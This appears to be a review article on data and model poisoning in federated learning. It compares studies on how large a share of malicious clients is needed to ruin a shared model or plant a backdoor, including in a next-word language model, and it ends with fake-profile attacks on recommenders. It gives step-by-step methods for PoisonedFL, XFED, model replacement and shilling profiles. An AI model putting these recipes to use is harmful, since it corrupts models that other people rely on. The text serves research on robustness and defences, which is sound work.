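The two ceilings are informed judgements rather than measurements, based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop. They also make more sense for very large systems than for small ones. For Gboard, 0.01% of clients is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. At the same price, $2,500 would buy about 1% of the clients in a federation of 10,000 phones.

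### Accuracy under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three cross-device federations in which the data varied strongly from client to client. With FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round for 500 rounds. With CIFAR10, it picked 25 of 1,000 clients per round for 1,000 rounds. With Purchase, where the task is to sort shoppers into 100 types by what they buy, it picked 25 of 5,000 clients per round for 500 rounds.

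For data poisoning, they gave each malicious client a large stock of mislabelled examples. For model poisoning, the client trained the model to make more errors instead of fewer and then, if the server used plain averaging, multiplied the resulting update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰. The introduction of their paper gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
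|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that federated learning is "highly robust" in practice, even with plain averaging. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of ten points to one client in ten thousand, especially as the paper argues elsewhere that a malicious competitor would profit from a loss of only a few points. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the FEMNIST losses. The introduction has 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, while the results section has about 2 and 5. And 0.01% of clients is about three clients on FEMNIST, but half a client on Purchase and a tenth of one on CIFAR10, so the model-poisoning figures for those two datasets do not describe any actual group of attackers.

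### What the random draw hides

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random client selection. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 clients are picked per round, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 200. Over 500 rounds, that happens two or three times on average, and there is about an 8% chance that it never happens.

Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a single malicious update is enough to ruin an averaged model for good. They report modest losses because they score each run by its highest accuracy in any round. If a malicious update wrecks the model in round 300, the score is the best accuracy from the first 299 rounds. The ten-point loss on FEMNIST therefore probably reflects how much the model still had to learn when the first malicious update arrived. By the same reasoning, about nine runs in ten would end with a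 useless model. An operator who saves every version and has test data could go back to an earlier one, but training would fail again at the next malicious update.

Cao and Gong similarly object that security depends on the worst case, and that a malicious client can ruin the final model if the server happens to select it near the end of training.

Random selection also protects less as rounds get larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that production systems select up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, about 39% of rounds that size would include at least one, compared with 0.5% of the rounds in their FEMNIST simulation. They acknowledge that larger rounds make model poisoning worse under plain averaging, but they did not simulate rounds near 5,000 clients.

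### Accuracy under robust rules

Their case is much stronger for servers that use even a simple defence. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack within the two ceilings caused a loss of more than one point on any of the three datasets. At 1% malicious clients, a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning, most losses were still below one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients to see whether damage built up slowly. There was no loss with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and the loss with norm-bounding was less than five points.

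Norm-bounding did about as well as the rules backed by proofs. On FEMNIST with 10% malicious clients, it lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean. It also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, because the server only has to measure the length of each update, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. Norm-bounding also removes the effect of multiplying an update by 10²⁰, so an operator has little reason to leave it out.

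Limiting how much data each client can contribute reduces the harm from data poisoning. In the main experiments, a malicious FEMNIST client held 20,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest one held about 20. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum, since phones can process only so much data in a round. Under that limit, robust rules lost almost no accuracy. The paper is again inconsistent about plain averaging, describing the losses as negligible even with 10% malicious clients in one passage and as "non-trivial" and dependent on the dataset in another. The client's own software can enforce the limit, since data poisoning doesn't alter that software.

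For cross-silo learning, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that each collect data from many users, some of whom supply mislabelled examples. Data poisoning had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. They did not simulate model poisoning in this setting because they consider it impractical. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there throughout training, or a partner would have to breach its contract and risk prosecution. This argument assumes that the partners know each other and have signed contracts, which may not be true of a commercial service's customers.

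### Attackers who invent clients

The two ceilings apply only to hijacked devices. Cao and Gong instead used fake clients to test MPAF, their attack that drags the model towards a useless one. They simulated 1,000 genuine clients on MNIST, Purchase and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets.

This agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings on plain averaging once a malicious client gets in. Robust rules required a much larger attack. On the Purchase dataset with a trimmed mean, 100 fake clients cut accuracy by 32% and 250 cut it by 49%, even though the server knew how many fakes there were. The result hardly changed when the server selected only 1% of clients per round, because the expected share of fakes in each round stayed the same.

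Adding norm-bounding to the trimmed mean helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST with 100 fake clients, the best clipping threshold gave 68% accuracy, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping. Lower thresholds weakened the attack further but also shortened honest updates so much that the model learned poorly.

*Fake or Compromised?* orders attacks by cost and impact and places MPAF at one end, as the attack that requires the least knowledge and ability. An attacker could also compromise a few real clients to learn what honest updates look like and add cheap fake clients to increase the number of malicious ones.

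Xie and colleagues found a weakness in MPAF that its designers had not noticed. Cao and Gong expected its pushes to add up from round to round, but when Xie and colleagues tracked the fake updates on MNIST with a trimmed mean, more than 35% of the parameters reversed direction from one round to the next, so much of the damage cancelled out. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, prevents such reversals:

1. Before training, the attacker picks a random direction, up or down, for each parameter and keeps it throughout.
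2. In every round, all fake clients push each parameter in its chosen direction. The attacker sets the strength of the push in proportion to how far the shared model moved in the previous round.
3. The attacker checks whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the chosen directions more often than chance would explain. In a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches would be enough.
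4. If it does not, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker reduces the strength by 30%.

The attacker needs no genuine data and need not know the server's defence. Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. They report this as 20%, the ratio of fake to genuine clients, but fake clients made up 16.7% of the total. The tests covered five datasets and nine aggregation rules or other defences, including plain averaging. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the attack reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse. On MNIST with a trimmed mean, it raised the error from 2% to 89%, compared with 11% under MPAF. The smallest increase, from 12% to 28%, was on Purchase with FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors.

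In tests on CIFAR-10 with varying numbers of fake clients, PoisonedFL defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME when there were 60 fakes, or 4.8% of all clients. These results contradict the idea that norm-bounding is sufficient in general, but not the finding that it is sufficient when 1% of clients or fewer are malicious.

### Malware that needs no coordination

Fake clients have to get past the operator's checks on new devices. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) returns to hijacked devices and tries to make them easier to use. In most earlier attacks, the malicious clients communicate in every round to agree on an update, which requires a command server that defenders can detect and shut down. XFED doesn't need this communication. The attacker spreads malware that recognises federated training on a phone and alters the update before the phone sends it.

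Each infected phone first computes φ, the result an honest client would send. It then sends

φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖

which is the honest result moved a distance μ in the opposite direction. The difficulty is choosing μ without seeing other clients' updates. If μ is too small the attack does nothing, and if it is too large the server rejects the update. XFED estimates it from how much the shared model has changed between rounds, because honest clients tend to differ by similar amounts. For each parameter, the phone takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting list of numbers is μ.

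Mouri and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious in most tests. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 95% to 14% under plain averaging and from 93% to 14% under FLAME. Accuracy fell less under the older rules, with the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum losing 12 to 15 points. Their largest test used the handwriting dataset EMNIST and 50,000 clients, 500 of them in each round. In that test, the trimmed mean lost 21 points and Multi-Krum lost 16. On MNIST, 5% malicious clients were enough to defeat five of the newer defences, including FLAME, but not the three older rules.

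Mouri and colleagues dispute Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is good enough for real systems. But XFED removes only the need to coordinate hijacked phones, while most of the obstacles that Shejwalkar and colleagues list lie in hijacking the phones and avoiding detection. To control five per cent of Gboard's installations, an attacker would still have to hijack 50 million phones. Most of the XFED experiments also simulate cross-silo federations, although the paper says that breaking into several well-defended organisations is extremely difficult.

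### Why the studies disagree

The next table puts one or two results from each study side by side and converts fake clients to a share of the total.

| Study | Malicious clients | Share of total | Dataset and rule | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 20 of 100 | 20% | MNIST, trimmed mean | 8 to 17 points |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | About 3 of 34,000 | 0.01% | FEMNIST, mean | 2 or 10 points |
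| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 340 of 34,000 | 1% | FEMNIST, norm-bounding | Under 1 point |
| Cao and Gong | 10 beside 1,000 | 1.0% | MNIST, mean | Down to random guessing |
| Cao and Gong | 100 beside 1,000 | 9.1% | Purchase, trimmed mean | 32% |
| Xie and colleagues | 240 beside 1,200 | 16.7% | CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 55 points |
| Mouri and colleagues | 10,000 of 50,000 | 20% | EMNIST, trimmed mean | 21 points |

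Much of the apparent disagreement about the share arises because studies test different aggregation rules. Plain averaging fails with very few malicious clients if they can send any update. Robust rules withstand 1% in the tests of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the later attacks defeat some of them at around 5%.

The newer studies conflict over which defences work. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and weights clients' updates by how closely they match its own. Xie and colleagues found that the PoisonedFL attack raised FLTrust's error on Fashion-MNIST from 17% to 88%. When Mouri and colleagues tested the same attack on the same dataset, the error rose by less than three percentage points. They concluded that FLTrust was the most reliable defence, even with 30% malicious clients.

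Differences in the simulations may explain this. PoisonedFL works by accumulating small shifts, and Xie and colleagues trained for more than 2,000 rounds in the MNIST runs they describe. Mouri and colleagues trained for about 250 rounds on Fashion-MNIST with 40 clients, which may have been too few for the attack to find a workable strength and build up. FLTrust also depends on the quality of the server's own data. On the Purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 74% to 62% when Mouri and colleagues made the mix of classes in that data more lopsided.

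Choices like these affect most of the literature on defences. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan and colleagues, surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six recurring flaws in how researchers test them. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which is so easy that models stay accurate under many attacks. About 40% used simple attacks such as label flipping, which had little effect on the trimmed-mean defence in the MNIST experiments of Fang and colleagues. The other flaws are giving all clients similar data, using a slow-learning version of federated training, testing only a narrow range of settings and using unfair measures of success. Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences and concluded that these flaws create a false sense of security.

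Khan and colleagues point out that papers on attacks can have the same flaws, for example by testing only small cross-silo federations. Testing on MNIST, however, strengthens the evidence for an attack that succeeds, because an easy dataset is harder to attack. Khan and colleagues kept the customary 20% malicious clients in their own experiments so that others could compare the results with earlier work. Xie and colleagues and Mouri and colleagues also use 20% as their standard setting, and neither group tests shares below 1%. It is therefore unknown how their attacks, PoisonedFL and XFED, would perform at the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider affordable.

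## What share of clients plants one chosen error?

Attackers need roughly 5% of clients or more to ruin a whole model when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. Planting one chosen error sometimes takes far fewer. In one experiment with plain averaging, eight malicious clients among about 80,000, or roughly 0.01%, were enough.

### Why a narrow error is cheap

Honest clients correct only the errors that affect the shared model's predictions on their own data. Suppose one parameter affects every prediction, and each honest update moves it a tenth of the way back to its proper value. If 1% of clients push the parameter up by 1 in every round, it settles about 0.1 too high, where the corrections from the other 99% cancel the push. Now suppose the parameter matters only for an input that no honest client has. No honest client corrects it, so it rises by 0.01 per round and is off by 1 after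 100 rounds.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, measured this effect on a model that predicts the next word a Reddit user will type. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker had to send an update of length 53. Using the rarer word "tastes" instead of "is" required a length of only 27, while using the rarer ending "palatable" required 90. A backdoor that combines an unusual trigger with a common ending therefore needs the smallest update. About 94% of this model's parameters describe individual words, and training on a user's posts changes only the words that occur in them, so honest users' updates seldom affect a rare phrase.

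Even an error that affects a whole class changes overall accuracy only a little. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), malicious clients labelled all their CIFAR-10 dog images as cats. With 40% of clients malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of that dataset. An error that affects one input in ten thousand can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

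### Replacing the whole model

Simply training on false examples works badly under federated averaging, because the average dilutes the attacker's update and later rounds erase most of what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore introduced model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update enough to survive the averaging. The server in their experiments computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/n) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − wₜ)

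Here n is the number of participants in the whole federation, η is the server's learning rate, and the sum covers only the participants picked for this round. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a model X that does the main task well but also makes the chosen error. Its training batches mix correct examples with false ones, so that X learns to distinguish the trigger from ordinary inputs.
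2. The attacker sets wₜ₊₁ equal to X and solves for the model w̃ that it must submit. The answer is w̃ = wₜ + (n/η)(X − wₜ) − S, where S is the sum of the other participants' updates.
3. The attacker ignores S, because honest updates largely cancel out near the end of training.
4. The attacker submits w̃ ≈ wₜ + (n/η)(X − wₜ).

Blanchard and colleagues used the same algebra to show that one client can control a mean, but their attacker had to know every other client's update. The factor n/η was 100 in both of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, so to raise a parameter by 0.02, an attacker sent an increase of 2. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can increase it each round and check the shared model for the error.

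The image experiment had 100 participants, ten in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify as birds any cars with a particular feature, such as green paint or a striped wall behind them. Only the attacker had pictures of such cars. The text experiment had 83,293 Reddit users, 100 in each round. In both experiments, one malicious participant in one round raised the success rate on the chosen inputs to almost 100%, with no effect on the main task. Training on false examples alone achieved nothing in a single round. One scaled update could also plant ten word-prediction errors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%.

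An attacker who controls several participants has more chances to be selected. On images, 1% malicious participants using model replacement did as well over 100 rounds as 20% who only trained on false examples. On text, 0.01% of participants, or eight users, achieved an average success rate of 50%. The server would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so a single selection can account for much of the attack's success. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many users supplying false examples would match that success rate. The introduction gives 400 (0.5%), while the results section gives 2.5% (about 2,000).

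### Clipping the scaled update

Scaling an update by 100 makes it unusually large, and norm-bounding counters this by scaling it back down. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this defence in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using digits handwritten by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold those 7s with the correct labels.

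In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. When the server clipped updates to a maximum length of 3, the attack failed and accuracy on the main task hardly changed. It failed even though every round included one attacker (equivalent to 3.3% of clients) who knew the limit and trained within it. An update of length 3, averaged with 29 others of similar weight, moves the model by only about 0.1, and honest clients with correctly labeled 7s can undo a shift that small. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but the attack weakened when the server also added a little random noise to the parameters.

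Even without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. It worked better when 3.3% of clients (about 113 people) were malicious than when 0.33% (about 11) were. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs many clients for reasonable success, though they acknowledged that a better attack within the same length limit might exist.

Clipping was less effective on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes similar tests on Reddit comments, where three chosen errors still had success rates of 60% to 70% with clipping at 10. On a set of tweets, the success rate was 43% with clipping at 15, and adding noise lowered it to 35%.

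### Rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded with attacks on inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. They chose inputs that are very rare but can occur naturally, which they call edge cases, because a defender can more easily detect inputs that never occur naturally. CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of aeroplanes but none of Southwest Airlines planes, so the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest planes as trucks. In other experiments, the attacker labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

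Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the attack:

- The attacker changes only the client's data, mixing edge cases with ordinary examples, and the client trains as usual. The attack was weak if the mixture had too few edge cases, but also if it had nothing else.
- The attacker changes the training program as well. Whenever the client's model drifts too far from the shared one, the program pulls it back to within a fixed distance, so that norm-bounding has nothing to clip.
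- The attacker also scales the update, as in model replacement, but keeps the result within the same distance.

The attacks succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, which is one or two of the 200 clients in the CIFAR-10 federation. Attacking less often delayed the backdoor but didn't prevent it if training continued long enough. The next table compares attacks that change only the data with attacks that also change the program. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

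| Defence | False data only | Altered training program |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounding | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Geometric median | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails on images, succeeds on tweets | Attack succeeds |
| Krum | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |

Krum even helped the attacker who altered the program. It selects a single update, so when that update is malicious, no honest updates dilute it. When Krum blocked an attack, it also blocked honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labeled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them.

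Wang and colleagues disagree with Sun and colleagues partly about which examples honest clients have trained on. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled edge cases, the attack weakened, but it remained fairly strong when those clients held half of all the edge-case examples. How well a chosen error survives therefore depends on both the share of attackers and how common the affected input is among honest clients.

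### The same attacks under common conditions

These studies used different federations, targets and attack schedules, so their figures are hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that runs the leading attacks and defences under the same conditions. In its tests, 10% of clients were malicious, the server picked clients at random, and each attack started after the model had converged. Attacks lasted 300 rounds, and malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples. The CIFAR-10 federation had 100 clients, and the FEMNIST federation had 3,550.

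The attacks here use three kinds of trigger besides edge cases. A fixed patch is a small pattern the attacker adds to an image. In the distributed version, each malicious client trains on one fragment of the patch. A3FL and IBA compute a trigger that suits the current shared model. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, first for CIFAR-10 and then for FEMNIST.

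| Attack | Mean | Norm-bounding | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58% / 65% | 49% / 67% | 83% / 86% | 5% / 0% |
| Distributed patch | 38% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 42% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Edge cases | 47% / 92% | 47% / 94% | 57% / 93% | 33% / 97% |
| A3FL | 97% / 60% | 90% / 65% | 100% / 86% | 32% / 3% |
| IBA | 100% / 98% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Several popular attacks did worse than their inventors had reported. The distributed patch works well only if the attackers take part in the same rounds, and random selection rarely puts them together. How well Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making backdoors last, worked depended on whether the malicious clients all trained on the same data. Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in published code. A3FL's code, for example, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much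 weaker once they corrected this.

Popular defences also did poorly. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded every time against all six detection methods tested. FLAME, which was designed to stop backdoors, caught only 12% of the malicious updates that carried the fixed patch, and 96% of the updates it rejected were honest. Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the direction of suspicious changes, kept the success rate of four of the five attacks below 1% on FEMNIST. But even with no attack, it produced a model that was 28% accurate, compared with 75% under plain averaging.

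However, IBA's figures overstate what poisoning achieves. Triggers of this kind fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had taken part, because they exploit weaknesses the model already has.

The learning rate, as much as the trimming, may explain why the trimmed mean looks worse than having no defence. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to a low 0.1 for the rules that use one. In a separate test, they found that a low rate slows an attack down and makes the backdoor last longer. The fixed patch on CIFAR-10 fits that pattern. Under plain averaging it reached 58% and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended, while under the trimmed mean it reached 83% but stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds.

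The benchmark confirms part of what each side claimed. When all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in a single round, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99% under plain averaging and zero with norm-bounding, which agrees with Sun and colleagues. But norm-bounding did little against clients that sent ordinary-sized updates for 300 rounds. It also had no effect on edge-case attacks, as Wang and colleagues had found, and Krum failed to stop these attacks on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, they succeeded less than half the time against either rule. All these tests used 10% malicious clients, so they do not show whether 1% or 0.01% would be enough under the same conditions.

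### When the attacker can only supply false labels

Model replacement requires control of the client program, as does any attack that keeps an update within a chosen length. Tolpegin and colleagues examined an attacker who can only relabel examples. They simulated 50 clients with similar data, with five taking part in each round, and had the malicious clients relabel all their examples of one class as another. The table shows how many percentage points the attacked class lost in recall, the share of its images that the model classifies correctly.

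| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as cats (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 25 | 50 | 69 |
| Shirts as T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | −1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 39 |

One malicious client in fifty did no harm, and even 10% did only modest damage. Every honest client has correctly labelled dogs and shirts, so most updates in every round counteract the attack. Relabelling aeroplanes as birds, a mistake that a model trained without the attack rarely makes, often did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats, which models already confuse.

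The server could also detect this attack. When Tolpegin and colleagues looked only at the parameters that feed the output for the attacked class, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate group, even when 2% of clients were malicious. The clients in their experiments all had similar data, so detection may be harder in a federation where honest clients' data differ.

The next table sorts the main results by what the attacker has to control.

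| Attack | What the attacker controls | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Client program | 0.01% on text, 1% on images |
| Edge cases with limited update length (Wang and colleagues) | Client program | 0.5% to 1% |
| Edge cases through data alone (Wang and colleagues) | Examples and labels | 0.5% to 1%, but Krum stops it |
| Chosen features or phrases through data alone (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Examples and labels | 0.5% or 2.5% on text, 20% on images |
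| Relabelling a whole class (Tolpegin and colleagues) | Labels | 10% for a small loss, 40% for a total one |
| IBA (Dao and colleagues) | Examples, labels and a trigger fitted to the shared model | 10%, the only share in the main tests |

Losing control of the client program therefore weakens an attack on common inputs much more than an attack on rare ones. A contributor who can only supply false labels can still realistically attack inputs that few others have labelled.

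Papers from 2026 still disagree about which kind of access matters more. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than submitting poisoned updates over several rounds. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) consider model poisoning far less practical than data poisoning because it requires more resources and system access and is easier for the server to detect.

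Liu and colleagues' own attack, aimed at federated models that inspect industrial products, uses only poisoned data. The attacker trains an image generator on deliberately mislabeled images until it produces pictures that look like one class but carry the label of another. The client then trains on these pictures as usual. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate 83.97% higher than that of earlier methods, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. A drop close to that limit could make the attack noticeable.

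### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker leaves, honest updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in the early rounds disappears quickly, because the model is still learning patterns common to all participants and the honest updates are large. One planted near convergence lasts much longer, because the honest updates are then smaller and mostly cancel out. Deployed federated models often keep training for as long as they are in use, so an attacker can wait until the model is near convergence.

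Rare triggers also last longer. The backdoor for cars in front of striped walls outlasted the one for green cars, probably because honest participants' pictures looked more like the green cars. Even a poor choice, such as a common phrase with a rare ending, worked for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

Dao and colleagues measured lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which the success rate stayed above 50%, and followed the image models for 300 rounds. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, the fixed-patch backdoor lasted 48 rounds and the edge-case backdoor 198. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero, but that figure is uninformative because its success rate had barely reached 50% during the attack. In two language models, backdoors planted by model replacement kept a success rate above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack.

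Relabelling a whole class does the least lasting damage. When Tolpegin and colleagues removed the malicious clients after round 75 of 200, recall recovered quickly and the final model was about as good as one that had never been attacked. When the attack continued to the end, the final model recognised 90% of coats if the last round had only honest clients, but 52% if it included at least one malicious client. If 10% of 50 clients are malicious and each round picks five, about 42% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. An operator who expels such attackers and trains for a few more rounds can expect the model to recover, whereas an error on a rare input may remain until honest clients supply enough correct examples of that input.

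## How many fake profiles shift a classic recommender?

An attacker who opens fake accounts on a recommender can supply only ratings, much like a federated client that can supply only false labels. A few dozen accounts are enough to shift some recommenders' predictions. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 25 fake users to a database of 7,463 genuine ones, an attack size of 0.33%. The predicted ratings of the promoted films rose by an average of one point on a 1-to-5 scale, but the result depended on the type of recommender and on what else the fake users rated.

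### The parts of a fake profile

A profile that rates only the promoted film has no effect in a system based on similar users, because the system measures similarity on the other films two people have both rated. Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, divides the items in a fake profile into four groups:

- The **target item** gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack.
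- The **selected items** are a small group chosen for their connection with the target or with the people the attacker wants to reach. Some attacks have none.
- The **filler items** make up most of the profile. The attacker usually picks them at random and draws their ratings from some distribution.
- The remaining items stay unrated.

The named attacks differ in how they choose and rate the selected and filler items, and therefore in what the attacker must know. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compare them by this cost:

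| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | None; the profile copies a genuine user's | Copied | Genuine users' complete profiles |
| Average | None | Scattered around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Random | None | Scattered around the average of all ratings | One overall average |
| Bandwagon | Bestsellers, rated highest | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
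| Segment | Favourites of one audience, rated highest | Lowest possible rating | What that audience likes |

The sampling attack comes from *Collaborative Recommendation*, a 2004 study by O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and Silvestre. They analysed mathematically how false ratings affect nearest-neighbour predictions, then showed in experiments that fake profiles could both push and nuke items. But Burke and colleagues point out that this attacker is as unrealistically well informed as Eve in the bookshop example. In *Recommender Systems* (2005), O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre found that attacks can succeed even with little such knowledge.

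Average ratings are often easy to get. MovieLens, the film recommender that Lam and Riedl's research group runs, displayed them to its users, and the Internet Movie Database publishes its own. An attacker may not need many of them, since Mobasher and colleagues found that rating a small subset of the films can work as well as rating all.

### How a fake profile becomes a neighbour

The user-based systems in these experiments work like the bookshop's, but they use up to 20 neighbours and correct for the fact that some people rate more generously than others. The predicted rating of a film for a user called Ana is

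p = m + Σ w(r − m′) / Σ w

Here m is Ana's average rating. For each neighbour, r is their rating of the film, m′ is their average rating and w is the correlation between their ratings and Ana's.

In this small example, the system uses only two neighbours. The site's average ratings for films A to D are 4.6, 3.9, 3.2 and 2.1.

| Profile | A | B | C | D | Target | Own average | Correlation with Ana |
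|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | ? | 3.5 | – |
| Bo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| Cy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| Fake (random attack) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| Fake (average attack) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.00 |

Without fake profiles, Ana's neighbours are Bo and Cy, who both rated the target below their own averages. The prediction is 3.5 + (0.89 × −1.2 + 0.80 × −0.4) / 1.69, or about 2.7. The random profile doesn't change the prediction because it correlates with Ana less strongly than Cy does. The average profile replaces Cy, and the prediction rises to 3.5 + (1.00 × 1.2 − 0.89 × 1.2) / 1.89, or about 3.6. A second copy of the average profile would also replace Bo and raise the prediction to 4.7.

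The attacker didn't need to know anything about Ana. Most people like the films that most other people like, so a profile built from average ratings resembles many users at once. A real average attack adds random variation to the ratings, so its profiles match less closely than this one.

Ana's predicted rating for the film rose by 0.9, from 2.7 to 3.6. The **prediction shift** of an attack is the average of such changes over all the users and target items tested. Even at 3.6, though, the film may still be far down Ana's list. The **hit ratio** is the share of users whose top N recommendations include the target. Two attacks with the same prediction shift can have different hit ratios, because a one-point rise often puts a film on someone's list if it starts at 4 but rarely if it starts at 2.

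### Twenty-five to a hundred fake users

Lam and Riedl used about a million MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films. They attacked 22 films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings, and compared two kinds of fake user. A RandomBot carries out the random attack, drawing its ratings from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6, the average of the whole dataset. An AverageBot carries out the average attack. Both rate every film, because the system gives little weight to a correlation based on few shared films. If a fake user shared only five films with Ana, the system would cut their correlation to a tenth of its value.

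Rating everything makes the attack much larger than the number of fake users suggests. A genuine user had rated 134 films on average.

| Fake users | Compared with genuine users (attack size) | Share of all users | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 1.34% | 1.32% | 25.4% |

Lam and Riedl tested these attacks on a user-based system and on an item-based one, which compares films instead of people. Besides prediction shift, they counted how many of the 22 target films appeared among a user's top 40 recommendations. They chose 40 because half of MovieLens recommendation searches ended within the first 40 films. In the table, a positive prediction shift means the predicted rating moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

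| Attack | Fake users | User-based: shift | User-based: change in top-40 places | Item-based: shift | Item-based: change in top-40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, RandomBot | 25 | 0.50 | +711% | 0.03 | +150% |
| Push, RandomBot | 100 | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.07 | +229% |
| Push, AverageBot | 25 | 1.03 | +1,286% | 0.36 | +158% |
| Push, AverageBot | 100 | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.47 | +117% |
| Nuke, RandomBot | 100 | 0.76 | −32% | −0.09 | +333% |
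| Nuke, AverageBot | 100 | 0.96 | −75% | 0.36 | −71% |

The results supported Lam and Riedl's hypothesis that algorithms differ in how they respond to shilling. Before the attack, the average user of the user-based system had 0.57 target films in the top 40. After a push by 100 AverageBots, the average user had about 11.5, or half of all the target films. In the item-based system, the strongest push raised the average only from 0.24 to about 0.8. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer item-based systems.

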